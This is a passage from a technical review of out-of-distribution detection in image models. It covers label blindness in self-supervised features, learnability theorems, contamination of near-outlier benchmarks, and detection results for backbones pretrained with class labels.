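| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 77.6 ± 8.0 (75.6) | 68.8 ± 1.7 (88.8) |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 77.6 ± 8.0 (69.1) | 70.2 ± 1.2 (88.2) |
| Rotation, nearest neighbour | 71.4 ± 9.1 (83.3) | 48.1 ± 2.2 (94.2) |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 71.1 ± 6.7 (82.6) | 47.9 ± 2.3 (96.1) |

They attribute SimCLR's better results to classes that look less alike, such as airplanes and dogs, and to features more relevant to those classes. This fits the theorem, which predicts failure only for labels independent of the training task. Rotation prediction on CIFAR-10 also fits, because knowing whether a picture shows a ship or a horse helps in telling which way up it is.

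Knowing the object should also help on CIFAR-100, but rotation prediction falls to chance there. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 leaves 75 known classes in the training set, and a held-out class is more likely to lie near one of 75 groups of features than one of seven or eight. A distance score could then miss it even if the features held the relevant information. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from a real loss of information.

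### What three random splits establish

There is fairly strong evidence that the detectors built without labels did worse than the supervised one, but much weaker evidence that they captured no information about the labels. If the reported spread is a standard deviation over three splits, a 95% confidence interval for SimCLR's nearest-neighbour AUROC on Faces runs from about 42% to 62%. This interval excludes the supervised result, but its upper end would still mean that the detector captured useful information about expressions. The spread is larger on CIFAR-10, presumably because the difficulty depends on which two or three of its ten classes are held out.

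The supervised network also differs from the SimCLR network in its score and its length of training (150 epochs, or passes through the data, against 500), as well as in its training labels. A supervised network with a nearest-neighbour score would have isolated the effect of labels on the features. However, Yang, Yu and Desell kept the self-supervised weights that performed best with a nearest-neighbour classifier. If that classifier used the class labels, as such classifiers normally do, the supposedly unlabelled detectors did badly even with a little help from labels.

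An AUROC reveals little about a detector's features, as Fano's inequality illustrates. On a balanced test, SimCLR's 64.4% on Food implies that its features carry at least 0.02 bits of information about which images are outliers. This rules out strict label blindness on Food, but little else. The supervised detector's 78.8% implies a minimum of only about 0.09 bits, even though its network was trained with labels for the known dishes.

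The features could also separate the classes even when the average AUROC is near 50%, because opposite rankings can cancel out. *Testing the Test* (2026) examines benchmarks that hold out one class of a dataset as the anomaly. If the held-out class lies where the known data are dense, its members can get lower anomaly scores than unusual members of the known classes, and the ranking can reverse from one held-out class to the next. An AUROC of 30% on one split and 70% on another would average 50%, even though the features separated the classes both times. The small spreads on Faces and Cars make such large differences between splits unlikely there, but rankings could still cancel within a split, where a detector might rank one missing expression too high and another too low.

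Mistakes in building a split can also lower a score. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents with memos as the outliers, because the network had trained on memos and the detector's stored examples included them. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 91.1%, and the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance rose from 63.4% to 92.4%. The Adjacent OOD benchmark avoids this error by keeping the held-out classes out of training. On Food-101, a few images of held-out dishes may still enter the training set under another dish's name, because some training images are mislabelled.

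Balachandran's corrected splits also show that adjacent outliers are not always hard to detect. With networks pretrained on documents and fine-tuned on the remaining document types, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC between 84.9% and 92.4% on each of four held-out types. In a collection of newsgroup posts, though, all the detectors fitted without outliers scored between 51% and 60% on one held-out group about Mac hardware. The difficulty evidently depends on the classes as well as on how they are split.

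Researchers had already split datasets by class in out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition, so Yang, Yu and Desell overstate the novelty of their task when they describe it as absent from earlier research on out-of-distribution detection. Their new contribution is to use random class splits to test a specific theory about detectors built without labels, on datasets where all the classes look alike.

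### What Theorem 4.1 proves

Yang, Yu and Desell argue that nearly every deployed system faces this kind of outlier. In their Theorem 4.1, "Unavoidable Risk of Overlapping OOD Data", they assume that a function $f$ assigns a label $y=f(x)$ to every input, that at least two labels exist, and that the training set is a finite random sample. They conclude that the next random input has a positive probability of having a label missing from that set.

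The proof is that any label that occurs could, by chance, be the label of every training example, in which case all the others would be missing. The probability in the theorem has to be an average over possible training sets, because a particular set may well contain every label.

A formula shows how large the risk is. If label $y$ has frequency $p_y$ and the training set has $n$ independent examples, the chance that the next input has an unseen label is

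$$P(\text{unseen label})=\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n$$

For seven equally common expressions and 28,709 training images, this is about $10^{-1922}$, which is positive, as the theorem requires, but too small to justify a detector. The value can be much larger when many classes are rare. Suppose a thousand skin diseases each account for one case in 100,000, and a hospital trains a model on 10,000 random cases. Each of these diseases has about a 90% chance of being absent from the training set, and together the absent ones make up about 0.9% of new cases.

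Yang, Yu and Desell's practical argument is better than the theorem. Real datasets are not random samples, and in particular they contain nothing from the future. A collection of disease images made today cannot include a disease that appears next year. Their contrasting example is aircraft of the Second World War, where collecting the data today carries no risk of missing later classes.

Neither argument shows that the unseen class will resemble the known ones. The theorem would also hold if the training set contained only cats and the unseen class were cars, which would be easy to detect as outliers. The proof concerns labels and doesn't specify how the inputs are distributed, so nothing in it corresponds to the word "overlapping" in the title. A new skin disease is likely to resemble known ones because it also appears on skin, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

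### Resemblance and overlap

"Overlap" has a precise meaning in learning theory, and similar-looking images may not satisfy it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, write $f_I$ and $f_O$ for the probability densities of in-distribution inputs and outliers. The two distributions overlap if the region

$$A_{overlap}=\{x: f_I(x)>0 \text{ and } f_O(x)>0\}$$

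has positive size under the measure that defines the densities. In other words, some of the same inputs must be able to occur in both groups.

Theorem 4.1 assumes that an image determines its label, so no image can belong to both a known and an unseen class. Photos of Ann looking happy and Ann looking angry may differ in only a few hundred pixels, but they are different images. The classes overlap only if some images are ambiguous, as when half of all annotators would call a face afraid and the other half would call it surprised. Shrinking images can also create overlap, for example if photos of two model years of a car become identical at 64 × 64 pixels.

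Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on in-distribution data, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration. Overlap generally makes this impossible. Suppose an input takes one of three values. Known inputs are A or B, half the time each, and outliers are B or C, half the time each. A detector should accept A and reject C, but the right decision for B depends on how common outliers are:

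| Share of outliers | Error if B is accepted | Error if B is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training data contain no outliers, so we cannot tell from them which row applies, however much data we collect. Fang and colleagues prove the general version of this result for any set of decision rules in which some rule makes the error on known inputs as small as desired and some rule, possibly a different one, does the same for the error on outliers. A set meets this condition if it includes both the rule that accepts every input and the rule that rejects every input.

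The AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outliers, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility results for it as well. In the same example, the best possible AUROC is 87.5%, which comes from ranking C as most anomalous, then B, then A. If the outliers were A or C instead, the best ranking would put A above B. The training data are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can find the best ranking in both.

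An algorithm could still give A and B the same score and C a higher one, which yields an AUROC of 75% either way. "Not learnable" therefore means that a detector can't be relied on to approach the best possible performance, not that it performs at chance. Strict label blindness is a stronger result because it forces an AUROC of 50%. The learnability theorems alone don't explain the poor results on Faces.

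Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper also proves that detection can be unlearnable even when known inputs and outliers never overlap, if the detector chooses from a limited family of rules. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that separation alone isn't sufficient even if the detector may use any rule and the number of training examples it needs may vary with the distribution. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and a gap might belong to a known class or to an outlier class.

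They also prove that detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance $\tau$ separates the known inputs from the outliers, or if the two don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. The first condition suits far outliers. For adjacent outliers, $\tau$ may be tiny, and a detector that accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training image could need an enormous training set. If the known images fill a region with 100 dimensions, halving $\tau$ multiplies the number of examples needed to cover the region by roughly $2^{100}$ in the worst case. Useful features avoid this by keeping only the few kinds of variation that matter for the label.

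Features can also make groups of images overlap when they have no members in common. If $z$ encodes only the person, Ann's happy and angry faces get the same vector, and the two groups coincide completely. This overlap, created by the network, is label blindness. Ambiguous images overlap before any network processes them, so no backbone can fix that. Comparing detectors with human annotators on the same splits would show how much of the shortfall on Faces comes from ambiguity, but Yang, Yu and Desell report no human results.

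### How researchers clean near-outlier benchmarks

Datasets used as near outliers often contain the known classes by accident. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the near outliers for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues exclude 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR's classes, as well as 1,305 images from Places365, a set of scenes used as a far outlier. For ImageNet, the near outliers are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and the much smaller NINCO.

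Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured the contamination in 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly paired with ImageNet. After excluding unclear images, they found objects from ImageNet's thousand classes in 59.5% of the images from a widely used subset of Places, 41.6% of those from SSB-hard and 2.5% of those from a set of plant photographs. Some of the supposed outlier classes were really known ones, such as "hayfield", which overlaps with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases the label was correct but the picture also contained a known object, such as a plate beneath a table knife.

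These errors penalise good detectors. In one picture of a desert road, a strong network recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and accepted the image with high confidence. The benchmark counted this as a mistake, but counted a weaker network as correct when it missed the pole and rejected the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing ImageNet classes, the FPR95 of a strong network fell by more than half in some cases.

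To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues chose candidate classes using dictionary definitions and biological taxonomies, then inspected every image. Each image was shown with a classifier's five best guesses to remind them of ImageNet's thousand classes. They discarded any image that contained an object from those classes, along with any doubtful case, which left 5,879 images in 64 classes. Some of the remaining classes are still very close to ImageNet's. The cat-faced spider, for example, is easily confused with the barn spider. They also used the set to compare kinds of pretraining.

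Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built *ImageNet-OOD* to contain outliers that differ from ImageNet in class but as little as possible in style. They drew candidates from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet's thousand classes come, and removed those classes and every broader or narrower category related to them. They also removed all living things, because the category system handles them inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't listed as a broader category of "cattle". They then spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can distinguish from the known ones and another 6 hours checking for mislabelled images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

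Their manual selection excluded pairs such as violin and viola, which annotators can hardly tell apart without seeing them side by side. This is sensible because the labels of such images are unreliable, but it removes some of the closest genuine outliers along with the false ones. A detector for a violin classifier should reject a viola, for example. The splits of Stanford Cars keep equally close pairs, along with any labelling errors in them.

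Cleaning also doesn't remove differences between sources when the outliers come from a separate collection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that many recent detectors are more sensitive to changes in style than to new classes. When they zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich, the classifier still called it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but the scores of two recent detectors, ranked against the images in ImageNet-OOD, moved almost 40 percentage points towards "outlier". On an ordinary benchmark, this sensitivity can help a detector catch outliers without using any information about their class, but it doesn't help with a held-out expression photographed in the same way as the others.

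The variety of the known classes also matters. A network that separates a thousand kinds of object has to encode many shapes, materials and parts, and some of these will probably distinguish an unfamiliar object too. A network trained on unlabelled faces is less likely to encode the position of the eyebrows. The same training method and score can therefore give good results with ImageNet as the known data and near-random results on Faces.

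Near-outlier benchmarks remain the standard test. *BootOOD* (2025), which introduces a self-supervised detection method, reports only near-outlier results in its main comparison because researchers widely consider near outliers the hardest to detect. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses SSB-hard and NINCO as its near outliers. If 41.6% of SSB-hard's images are in fact in-distribution and get the same scores as other in-distribution images, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only 79%. Wrong labels in the test set may therefore explain a low score on SSB-hard. Detectors may also score high on a cleaner set because of differences in style that held-out classes don't have.

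## Whether the theorem covers models pretrained with labels

Yang, Yu and Desell limit their result to detectors built without labels, writing that their theory "does not extend to pretraining due to the use of labels". Their proof of Theorem 3.1 does not require this limit, because the algebra is the same whether the training target is a rotation angle chosen by a computer or a class label assigned by a person. Yang, Kar and colleagues later applied the same argument to networks trained on class labels.

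Labels change how much the training target has in common with the classes of the deployed task, and which images the network learns from, both of which matter for detection.

### A bound for pretraining labels

Let $y_p$ be the pretraining label and $y_t$ the class in the deployed task, which may be a known or a held-out one. Suppose that the image determines $y_p$, and that the features $z$ are sufficient for $y_p$ and fully compressed. Then $y_p$ determines $z$, as with any other training target, so $H(z\mid y_p)=0$. It follows that

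$$I(z;y_t)\;\le\;I(z,y_p;y_t)\;=\;I(y_p;y_t)+I(z;y_t\mid y_p)\;=\;I(y_p;y_t)$$

The inequality holds because learning $y_p$ in addition to $z$ can't reduce the information available about $y_t$. The last term is zero because $y_p$ determines $z$. Sufficiency also means that $z$ determines $y_p$, so the two sides are equal. Fully compressed features therefore carry exactly as much information about the target classes as the pretraining labels do.

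If compression is incomplete, some superfluous information remains, and the bound becomes

$$I(z;y_t)\;\le\;I(y_p;y_t)+H(z\mid y_p)$$

One superfluous bit is enough to distinguish happy faces from sad ones, so the bound is informative only for networks that come close to full compression.

Yang, Yu and Desell give an informal version of this when they discuss caption pretraining. They write that detection will be poor when the pretraining data and the in-distribution labels share little or no mutual information. Their conclusion follows for fully compressed features, but not for features that retain more information than their training target required.

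### What pretraining changes

Corollary 3.3 doesn't cover models pretrained with labels. It applies to a network trained on the in-distribution images, which is why Yang, Yu and Desell needed a lemma about selecting images by class. A pretrained backbone has finished training before anyone chooses the known classes, and its training data may include images from the held-out classes.

The lemma has to be replaced with the assumption that the features still depend only on the pretraining label when the network processes images from the target dataset. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. A network could map all its training pictures of violins to one vector and still map two unfamiliar faces to different vectors, because compression on the pretraining data doesn't constrain the features of other images.

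Independence also has to hold in the pretraining data. Suppose one pretraining class is "bridegroom", and bridegrooms smile more often than other people in that data. Encoding smiles then lowers the training loss, and the frozen network will still encode smiles in a dataset where everyone smiles equally often.

The requirement that the image determines the label also matters. Suppose half the people in a collection smile, and annotators call a portrait "attractive" 60% of the time if the person smiles and 50% of the time otherwise. The label then carries only 0.007 bits about smiling. But a representation sufficient for the label must separate smiling faces from the rest, because the probability of the label differs between them, so it carries the full bit about smiling. A very weak dependence can therefore preserve a feature completely in theory, though in practice the reduction in training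 loss may be too small for the network to learn the feature.

Pretraining usually involves far more classes than a task such as rotation prediction. Labels for a thousand equally common classes carry nearly 10 bits of information, compared with 2.8 bits for seven expressions, so pretraining labels rarely carry too little information. However, they may not make the distinctions that the task requires.

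Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They analyse a linear classifier whose classes are equally spread clouds of points around different means. Under what they call mild training assumptions, the trained classifier responds only to directions in the space

$$S=\mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\dots,\mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

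which the differences between class means generate. If a new class differs from a known one only in directions outside $S$, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both. With $k$ classes, $S$ has at most $k-1$ dimensions, so two classes give a single direction. If there are many more classes than input dimensions, $S$ may cover the whole input space and leave nothing for the classifier to ignore. Long and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear models, but with restrictive assumptions such as independent inputs, and they describe the extension as conceptual.

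### How pretraining labels relate to the target classes

The bound separates three cases:

| Pretraining labels | Example | Information about the target in fully compressed features |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the target classes | Breed names, for a task with the same breeds | All of it |
| Partly inform the target classes | "Dog" and "bird", for a task with breeds and species | Some |
| Are independent of the target classes | People's names, for expressions that everyone shows equally often | None |

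If the pretraining labels determine the target classes, even fully compressed features keep all the information the detector needs, so its errors must come from the score or from missing in-distribution labels. If the pretraining labels are independent of the target classes, fully compressed features are strictly label-blind, even though people supplied those labels.

The case in between is less obvious. Suppose there are eight equally likely fine classes, and the pretraining labels merge classes 1 to 4 into A and classes 5 to 8 into B. Fully compressed features then encode only whether an input belongs to A or B, which is 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the fine class. The detector's builder holds out class 8.

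Of the known inputs, 4/7 belong to A and 3/7 to B, while every outlier belongs to B. The best possible detector ranks B as more anomalous than A. An outlier then outscores the known inputs in A and ties with those in B, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{4}{7}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{7}=\frac{11}{14}\approx 79\%$$

Whether a detector achieves this depends on its score:

| Score | Value for A | Value for B | AUROC |
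|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training vectors | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 − share of the training data with the same features | 0.43 | 0.57 | 79% |
| 1 − maximum softmax probability over the known classes | 0.75 | 0.67 | 21% |

Nearest-neighbour distance measures only whether the coarse class is familiar, and both A and B are. A little random noise in the features would leave the result near 50%. The softmax score ranks the inputs in the wrong order because the classifier has to divide A among four known classes but B among only three, so it is more confident about B, where all the outliers are.

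The score based on rarity succeeds only because the fine classes are equally common. If classes 5, 6 and 7 were each twice as common as each of classes 1 to 4, B would hold 60% of the known inputs and look more normal than A, so the AUROC would fall to 30%.

Adding coarse classes raises the best possible AUROC but doesn't improve the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance. With 20 coarse classes of five fine classes each, the best possible AUROC for one held-out class is 98%, but nearest-neighbour distance stays at 50%. If every test image comes from the same coarse class, however, the best possible AUROC is also 50%.

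### Detection after training on coarse or mismatched labels

Long and colleagues tested that last situation with dogs. They kept 100 of ImageNet's 126 dog classes as known breeds and held out the other 26. They trained some networks with the 100 breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 other kinds of object. Other networks learned the breeds as 100 separate classes. They then tried 15 detection methods on the held-out breeds.

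The AUROCs ranged from 50.0% to 53.0% with the breeds merged and from 58.9% to 76.5% with the breeds separate. The AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance rose from 50.3% to 75.4%. That score uses no labels itself, so the improvement must come from the features.

They also used DomainNet, a collection of images labeled by both object and style, such as painting or clip art. Networks trained to name the style detected held-out objects with AUROCs between 49.3% and 52.5% when each of three styles was left out of training in turn. Networks trained to name the object reached 60.7% to 76.3%.

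Both results agree with the bound, but they don't establish that the features had lost the information, since an unsuitable score would also give an AUROC near 50%. These networks also learned from images of the known classes, so a backbone pretrained on other data might behave differently.

Another experiment gives better evidence of a loss. Long and colleagues replaced ImageNet's thousand labels with broader parent categories and retrained the network. To measure how separable known inputs and outliers were, they then trained a linear classifier on the network's frozen features, using examples of both. Separability and the best detection results both fell with the broader labels. A poor choice of score can't explain the fall in separability, because the classifier learned from the outliers directly.

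Another of their results is hard to reconcile with full compression. When clip art was the missing style, an object-trained network detected it with an AUROC of 53.0% using maximum softmax probability and 73.7% using nearest-neighbour distance. The features reflected a difference in style that barely affected the network's confidence. The theorem allows this because it doesn't constrain features for a style absent from training.

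### Class collapse

Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to give images of the same class similar features and images of different classes dissimilar ones. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu et al., 2022) defines class collapse, a geometric version of full compression, as the state in which all points of a class have the same representation. A collapsed network with $K$ classes produces only $K$ different vectors, which encode only the class. A sufficiently flexible network reaches this state when it minimises the supervised contrastive loss.

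Chen and colleagues studied how well such features distinguish subclasses that shared a label in training. They count a prediction as correct only if the right subclass gets at least $\gamma$ times the probability of the wrong one, with $\gamma>1$. They proved that the error approaches its maximum of 1 as the amount of data grows. Collapsed features give both subclasses about the same probability, which always counts as an error under this definition.

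Spreading out the vectors within a class doesn't necessarily help distinguish its subclasses. If two images of the same class swap vectors, the loss stays the same, so the spread may have nothing to do with the subclasses. Chen and colleagues therefore added both a loss term that spreads out each class and an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the image from its features. Together these improved performance at distinguishing subclasses by an average of 11.1 points across five datasets. The images evidently contained subclass information that training with the ordinary loss hadn't preserved in usable form.

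The loss function alone doesn't explain when collapse extends to new images. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the collapse to gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the precise mechanism as still not fully understood.

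### Coarse and fine pretraining labels

If labels determine what a network retains, finer pretraining labels should produce more informative features. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k using labels from different levels of its category tree, then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet's thousand classes. Accuracy rose with the number of pretraining classes.

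They explain this with a theorem about a small two-layer network. In their model, an image contains common features, which all subclasses of a category share, and rarer features specific to one subclass. For example, the shape of the ears may distinguish most cats from dogs, but classifying a close-up of fur requires the rarer features. A network trained on coarse labels learns only the common features well, so its error becomes negligible on ordinary images but stays substantial on images without those features. Training on fine labels makes the rarer features as useful within their own subclasses as the common ones, and the error becomes negligible on both kinds of image.

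A network trained on coarse labels may never learn the rarer features, because the common ones already make its training loss small. This mechanism doesn't require compression. In the information bottleneck account, the network instead discards details that its task doesn't need. Either way, the features lack the detail, so the success of fine labels isn't specific evidence for label blindness.

Factors other than the number of classes also matter. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), an earlier version of the study, includes experiments with plant and animal photographs. The benefit depended on a meaningful label hierarchy and on good alignment between the pretraining and target labels, as the bound would suggest.

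Both versions study pretraining labels that are finer than the target classes. For a detector of held-out breeds or expressions, the pretraining labels are often coarser than the target classes. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that ImageNet pretraining gave minimal benefits on two small datasets with fine-grained classes. They also found that many common forms of regularisation, which limits overfitting, slightly improved ImageNet accuracy but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. Training can therefore improve features for the pretraining labels while losing other information. Even so, across 16 networks and 12 datasets, ImageNet accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the accuracy of frozen features on the other tasks.

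### Information that the labels did not require

Full compression makes a definite prediction about how well anyone can recover finer classes from the features. If a network trained on five labels produces only five different vectors, a classifier that reads those vectors can name at most five of ten equally common classes correctly, for an accuracy of 50%. Several experiments exceed such ceilings by a wide margin:

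| Labels used in training | Test of the features | Ceiling under full compression | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 merged pairs of CIFAR-10 classes | Classify the 10 original classes | 50% | 93% |
| 20 coarse CIFAR-100 classes | Match an image to one of the same fine class | 20% | 37.1% |
| 11 coarse ImageNet classes | Classify the 1,000 original classes | 1.1% | 60.4% |
| 1,503 people's identities | Classify 7 expressions | 14.3% | 44.4% |

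Yang, Steinhardt and Hu report the CIFAR-10 result in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023). They paired the classes without regard to meaning, for example airplanes with dogs, and trained a network until each pair's features appeared to have collapsed to a point. Each apparent point contained two clusters, one for each original class, which remained even after 1,000 passes through the data. The researchers found the clusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier to recognise them. After they matched the clusters to class names, the classifier was about as accurate as a network trained on all ten labels.

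The two results for coarse CIFAR-100 and ImageNet labels come from *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2020). Training on coarse labels gave lower results than training on fine labels, which reached 71.8% on the CIFAR-100 test and 76.2% on the ImageNet test. On ImageNet, coarse labels also did worse than no labels, which gave 67.5%. Adding the label-free objective to coarse-label training raised its ImageNet result to 70.4%.

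The ImageNet features also did much better with a linear classifier than with distances. When Xu and colleagues looked up the most similar image, it belonged to the right class only 21.1% of the time. The classifier learned from labelled examples of all thousand classes, but a detector wouldn't have any for the held-out classes. Only about an eighth of the thousand classes were dogs, so the average accuracy doesn't show how well the features separated breeds.

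Similar-looking classes are a harder test than airplanes and dogs. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained a network on CIFAR-100's natural categories, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together in the features, as were crabs and lobsters. Buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed separate from the bicycles and motorcycles. The hidden clusters on CIFAR-10 appeared in two common network designs but not in a third, VGG.

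Schwartz and colleagues' experiment with faces is closer to the problem of held-out expressions. Identity and expression were independent in their test images, so features fully compressed to identity would leave a classifier guessing among seven expressions. The classifier was 44.4% accurate, which by Fano's inequality implies that the features carried at least 0.38 of the 2.8 bits about expression. Features from a network trained on expressions reached 53.4%, only nine points more.

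Information about expression was also easier to read out from deeper layers. Accuracy was 17.6% after the first layer, 23.0% after the second of three large blocks and 44.4% after the last. An untrained network stayed near chance at every depth. A network trained to classify aerial images of land reached 33.0% without training on faces, so much of what the identity network retained may come from general visual features learned from many kinds of labels.

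## Results for models pretrained with class labels

Researchers have mostly used outliers from a second dataset to test backbones pretrained with class labels, usually after fine-tuning the backbone on the known classes. The results are often excellent, but they are weaker evidence of how well these models detect held-out classes, such as a new expression on a familiar kind of face.

### ImageNet-21k transformers on CIFAR

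Until 2021, the best published AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers was about 85%. Fort and colleagues raised it to 96.2%. They took networks pretrained with ImageNet-21k labels, fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100, and computed either the class-based Mahalanobis distance or the maximum softmax probability. For comparison, they did the same with a self-supervised DINO transformer.

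| Network | Pretraining labels | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (convolutional), small | ImageNet-21k | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT (convolutional), large | ImageNet-21k | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | ImageNet-21k | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B transformer | ImageNet-21k | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| ViT-B with convolutional first stage | ImageNet-21k | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
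| ViT-B, fine-tuned for fewer steps | ImageNet-21k | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B, DINO | None | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the best network reached 98.5%.

The detector's 96.2% matches the score of about 96% that Fort and colleagues got by eye, but their task was easier. They knew the ten outlier classes in advance and only had to look for those, whereas the detector had to recognise that an image belonged to none of a hundred known classes.

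### Pretraining labels that cover the outliers

ImageNet-21k has 21,843 categories, which include all ten CIFAR-10 classes in some form (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). The network had therefore probably learned to classify the outliers before it was trained on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues report this objection for the reverse pair, where CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, raise it about a transformer that outperformed other networks of similar accuracy in their ImageNet experiments, because its pretraining had included categories that they used as unseen classes.

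Using a backbone pretrained with class labels is legitimate, but it makes for a weak test of label blindness, because even fully compressed features still separate the pretraining classes. A high AUROC on CIFAR therefore can't show how a detector would handle classes that its pretraining labels didn't distinguish.

The DINO comparison gives a rough idea of how much the labels contributed. To make it fairer, Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning early for one of the transformers pretrained with labels, so that both networks classified about 89% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. The network pretrained with labels scored 4.3 points higher at outlier detection with Mahalanobis distance and 7.6 points higher with softmax. Labels for the outlier classes presumably account for only part of that lead, since the other ImageNet-21k labels also shape the features and the two networks learned by different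 methods. The DINO network's detection score of 88.8% was also above the earlier record.

The small BiT network learned from the same ImageNet-21k labels as the transformers but reached only 81.7%, below the earlier record, so labels that cover the outliers are evidently not enough. A cleaner experiment would remove the CIFAR-10 categories from ImageNet-21k and pretrain the transformer again, but Fort and colleagues worked with existing checkpoints.

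They also tested outliers that nobody could have labelled in advance. The known data were DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, and the outliers came from classes discovered after 2016. A transformer was pretrained to fill in missing letters of unlabelled sequences, then fine-tuned on the ten known classes. Its AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network. Pretraining labels can't explain any of this improvement, though the design of the network may explain some of it.

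### Frozen ImageNet-21k features with a few labelled outliers

In one experiment, Fort and colleagues froze the ImageNet-21k backbone and trained a linear classifier on its features, using the CIFAR-100 training images and a few labelled images from each CIFAR-10 class. They scored each input by the total probability the classifier gave to the known classes, with a low total indicating an outlier.

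| Labelled images per outlier class | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 98.7 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 99.7 |

A deployed detector wouldn't normally have labelled outliers, so these figures don't measure ordinary detection. But by Fano's inequality, an AUROC of 97.7% on a balanced test means that the frozen features carry at least 0.51 of the 1 bit needed to tell known inputs from outliers, so the backbone is far from label-blind on this pair.

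Fort and colleagues plotted the frozen features of CIFAR-100 turtles and sunflowers together with those of CIFAR-10 automobiles, which were the outliers. The three classes formed separate groups, but the automobiles' outlier scores, based on the Mahalanobis distance, stood out only after fine-tuning.

### Frozen features without any labels

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, came close to the 96.2% without any labels. They froze DINOv3-L, the large version of DINOv2's self-supervised successor, and fitted a detector to its features of unlabelled CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the detector's AUROC was 94.3%.

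Their detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the stored features. This model estimates $s(z)$, the gradient of the log density at $z$, after adding a little noise to the features. ReSCOPED then compares the squared length of the gradient with the curvature of the log density:

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla_z s(z)}$$

For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)=-z$ and the denominator is $d$. Typical points have a squared length of about $d$, so their $T$ is about 1. Real features have other typical values of $T$, which ReSCOPED learns from the known data. It classifies an input as anomalous if its $T$ is rare in that data. Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level on a different task, with house numbers and celebrity faces, so they didn't tune it to CIFAR.

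The 94.3% result shows that a detector can separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 without any pretraining labels. However, DINOv3's enormous training set probably still contained many unlabeled pictures of the outlier classes, such as cats and trucks. DINOv3-L is also larger than the transformers that Fort and colleagues used.

Barkley and colleagues also compare four frozen backbones of the same nominal size, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. One is a Google transformer that ends in a classification layer, so Google presumably trained it on class labels. The other three are self-supervised. The Mahalanobis distance uses one global mean, so neither score needs in-distribution labels.

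| Frozen ViT-B backbone | AUROC, global Mahalanobis | AUROC, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| Google ViT, with classification layer | 86.9 | 75.9 |
| DINO | 89.5 | 81.9 |
| DINOv2 | 95.2 | 89.4 |
| DINOv3 | 92.3 | 91.9 |

The Google transformer came last with both scores. On the same pair of datasets, Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B reached 98.4% with class means. The checkpoints may differ, but a gap of more than 11 points suggests that much of the success in 2021 came from using in-distribution labels for fine-tuning and class means, rather than from the pretraining labels alone.

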